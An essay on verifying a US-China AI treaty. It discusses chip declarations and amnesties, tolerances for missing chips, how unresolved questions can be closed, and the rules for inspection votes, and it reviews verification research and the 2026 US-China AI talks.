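Romania is an encouraging example. In 1992 its new government told the IAEA that the former communist regime had secretly separated plutonium, and asked for a special inspection. The agency's Board informed the Security Council but did not treat the old offence as a continuing threat. This was an easy case, because the people confessing had not committed the offence and the amount of plutonium was under a gram.

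A cheating state could abuse an amnesty by training a forbidden model and declaring the chips only when inspectors get close. The treaty could prevent this by accepting a correction only before inspectors have asked about the item, and only if the state puts the chips under monitoring and opens the records of how they were used. The amnesty could be generous in the first year, when opening declarations are bound to contain mistakes, and stricter after that.

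Many of China's chips may be smuggled, which would further complicate a declaration. Owners who declared smuggled chips would be admitting that they had bought goods in breach of American export rules. Beijing could promise not to punish them, but Washington would also have to promise not to use the declaration against the suppliers, and American prosecutors and members of Congress would probably resist.

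Some gaps will remain after every correction. If the treaty tolerates none, honest states will fail all the time and accusers will learn to ignore failures, including those caused by cheating. If it tolerates 0.5% a year, a guilty state with a million chips can divert 5,000 every year. After ten years it would have 50,000, enough to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 19 months. The limit should therefore apply to the total missing since the agreement began.

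The limit would also have to shrink as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, for example, 250 missing chips in the sixth year would be as worrying as 8,000 in the first. A state whose losses had been within the limit for years could exceed it without losing another chip. It would be fairer to give the state advance notice of each reduction and let it accept more frequent inspections in place of records it can no longer find.

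### Closing the file

Accused states want questions about their programs to expire. Records disappear and witnesses die, so an innocent state finds an old question harder to answer every year. Accusers reply that a guilty state would wait for the questions to expire. Recent history supports both sides. UNMOVIC reopened the missile account that UNSCOM had nearly closed, and Israeli agents stole Iran's weapons archive after the IAEA had closed its file.

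A rule that a closed question can be reopened only on new evidence would handle both cases fairly well. The stolen archive would have counted as new evidence, but the doubt about Iraq's 14 target missiles probably would not have, because it rested mainly on how odd Iraq's explanation sounded.

Questions that were never resolved are harder to handle. Missing chips wear out, so a treaty could let doubts about them lapse after, say, eight years of clean inspections. A trained model doesn't wear out, and its owner can keep a copy on a few disks, but newer models eventually overtake it. A doubt about a secret training run could therefore lapse once openly monitored models were clearly better than anything the run could have produced.

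The rule for voting on inspections matters as much as the choice of judges. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. Under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, at least 30 of 51 council members must approve an inspection. An innocent state with powerful enemies should prefer the first rule, because its enemies can't easily block a visit that would help it, though a state that fears harassment might prefer the second.

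The Security Council is a poor judge of an accusation between Washington and Beijing, because each can veto its resolutions. Daley imagines both governments running a technical secretariat that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for managed access when the two don't match. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

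Separating the technical finding from the political response would help. The secretariat would report how likely its checks were to find a violation, and governments would decide what to do about it. But no panel can create shared assurance if the parties distrust it. Two rivals that can't agree on neutral judges might each have to appoint half the panel and publish both opinions when it splits, which would leave the accused state roughly as unable to clear itself as before.

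He also warns that the rules interact. More access shows inspectors more about compliance, but also more about unrelated secrets. If the inspected state responds by restricting what they see, more doubt remains, and opponents of the treaty at home can use that doubt to demand still more access. He therefore proposes that new demands for access rest on tested evidence. His example is a modest agreement that allows states to carry out large training runs if they declare them and accept monitoring. A state then has less to gain from hiding a run, though a leading state that expected a decisive advantage might still hide one.

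### What AI researchers think states could verify

In July 2025, the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. The report calls the state trying to show its compliance the Prover and the state checking it the Verifier. It lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims as one of the challenges, and how certain the Verifier must be as one of the political choices. It also sorts possible AI agreements by whether states could verify them.

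| Agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

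Their "yes" for data centres is more impressive because they assume difficult conditions. They suppose that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. One scheme they propose would need special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, plus a data centre verified by both sides that can process confidential records. They think other states can learn little about a country's computations without its cooperation, so an innocent state would have to cooperate actively.

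An accused state can't use any of this yet, and the hardware would not rule out a cluster in a building where it isn't installed.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how governments can turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. It divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Harack and colleagues give a rough timetable, but Shih and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding acceptable ones will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

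The two papers are compatible. Harack and colleagues estimate what serious investment could achieve, and Shih and colleagues describe what the United States and China would have to work out together, including how to do the research in a way both trust. The second paper binds neither government, but it has authors from both countries, which is mildly encouraging because a standard of clearance written only by American researchers would carry little weight in Beijing.

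### What Washington and Beijing had announced

The US and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about inspecting each other. On 20 September 2026 in New York, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls.

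Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two items as the American account. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House fact sheet didn't define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

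In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

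Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

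By the end of November, the two governments had announced talks, a channel whose rules they had not published, and a spoken understanding about military decisions. None of these commits either side to declare its chips, keep records for the other or admit inspectors. The channel could still help an innocent state if officials used it to ask about a puzzling building before making a public accusation. But each side would have to take the other's word, and Harack and colleagues doubt that states could yet verify even the detection of AI emergencies.

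Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, VOA reported. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). So the two countries are in dispute over goods that a chip declaration would have to list.

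### An accuser that has already decided

A government that has decided to attack will ignore any standard. If Butt is right that the United States wanted a war in 2003 to demonstrate its power, no rule on closing questions would have prevented the invasion of Iraq. Russia had already invaded Ukraine when it made both of its accusations in 2022, and a clean inspection would not have made it withdraw.

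An attacker usually wants other states to help, or at least not to get in the way. In March 2003 the United States and Britain gave up on a second Security Council resolution because they could not win enough support, and Turkey's parliament had refused to let American troops invade from its territory. Many governments had other reasons to refuse, so this doesn't prove that the inspectors' reports swayed them. But a finding that Iraq had met an agreed standard would have made it easier for them to refuse and harder to justify joining.

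A neutral finding that clears the accused state can also make attacking it more harmful to the accuser. With the earlier 20-to-1 stakes, an accuser acts when its suspicion exceeds 4.8%. If attacking a cleared state would do the accuser five times as much harm, through lost allies, trade and votes at home, the threshold rises to 20%. This works best on a government that is undecided or depends on its allies, and badly on a great power that can act alone. Such powers are also the most likely to accuse each other over AI.

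A formal standard can also hurt an innocent state. If the state narrowly fails, perhaps over records it lost without intending to deceive, its accuser can quote the official verdict, as American and British officials quoted the UN's doubts about Iraq. The treaty should therefore use separate terms for a proven breach and a question inspectors couldn't resolve, and an unresolved question should lead only to further inspection. Accusers would still blur the two, but allies reading the finding could tell them apart.
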